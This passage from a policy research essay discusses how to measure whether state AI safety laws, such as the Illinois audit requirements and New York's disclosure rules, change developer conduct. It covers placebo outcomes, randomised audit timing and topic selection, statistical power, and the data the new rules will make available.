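| Days between finding a serious flaw and fixing it | Conduct | Auditors |
| Share of job advertisements for safety work | Conduct, roughly | Public job postings |
| Number of required subjects that the framework covers in detail | Disclosure | Published frameworks |
| Reliability of the developer's ordinary service | Placebo | Public outage records |

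Outsiders could start studying the job advertisements now, since Epoch archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings daily. An advertisement shows only that a company wants to hire, but the archive is dated and the companies can't revise it later.

A placebo outcome is one that the law shouldn't affect, such as the reliability of a developer's service. A growing developer may run a more reliable service because it can afford more engineers, but an audit of catastrophic risk shouldn't prevent ordinary outages. If reliability improves as much as safety when the audits begin, growth probably explains both. The analysts should also repeat the analysis as if the audits had begun a year earlier and check that it shows no effect.

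Data on resources should be dated as precisely as the outcomes. The R&D compute figures in Denain and Wu's comparison cover calendar 2024 for OpenAI, October 2024 to September 2025 for MiniMax, and July 2024 to June 2025 for Z.ai. That is acceptable for their purpose, but a study of safety would need revenue, cash, staff and R&D compute for the same quarter at every developer. Analysts should control for values from before the audits, since the audits could have affected later ones. They should also record total R&D compute, since the size of the final training run is a poor measure of what a developer can afford.

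#### Drawing lots for audits

Illinois could randomise the timing of the audits, since it can't leave any large developer out as a comparison group. Suppose eight developers agree to let the state draw lots, with four audited in early 2028 and four in the autumn. Researchers would compare the two groups in the summer. There are 70 ways to choose four developers out of eight, so a permutation test could give a p-value as low as 0.014. However, the later group would know its audit was coming and might prepare for it in the summer, which would make the audits look less effective.

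Randomly selecting topics instead of developers would use the data better. California and Illinois both list ten topics that a developer's framework must cover, such as protecting model weights and managing the risks of internal use. Auditors could check all ten as the law requires, then examine five of them in much greater depth. The state would pick the five at random after the developer had finished the year's work, so that nobody could prepare for only those. A year later, researchers would compare progress on those five with progress on the other five.

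Both groups of subjects belong to the same developer, so money, leaders and culture could not explain a difference between them. With eight developers and a correlation of 0.5 between subjects at the same developer, this study could detect an effect of about 0.45 standard deviations. If a developer learned something from a deep check and applied it to all its subjects, the study would miss that effect. Like the inspection lotteries, it would also leave out the effect of the law itself.

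#### What data the new rules will provide

From 1 January 2027, large developers must file disclosure statements in both New York and Illinois. New York's statements are more useful for research. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, and private companies must tell the state who owns 5% or more of them. The ownership information would help officials work out which affiliates' revenue counts.

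These registers cover only developers above the cutoff. A regression discontinuity or a test for bunching also needs data on developers just below it. SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic model reports too, which will help identify some of those just below the cutoff, but the reports don't have to include revenue.

The Illinois audits will provide the first regular outside evidence of conduct at every large developer. Each developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of its audit within 30 days of receiving it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the law the governor signed, requires auditors to describe material deviations from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce them. Researchers could code these findings the same way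 for each developer and year. The reliability of the findings depends on the auditors' access. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best, and auditors at that level still rely heavily on information from the company.

Incident data will be harder to use. California must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents from 2027, but it will be anonymous and combine incidents from all developers, so nobody could link an incident to a developer's revenue or audit date. The original incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. California could let a few researchers analyse them in confidence, or have its own staff run an analysis that researchers designed in advance and publish only the estimates.
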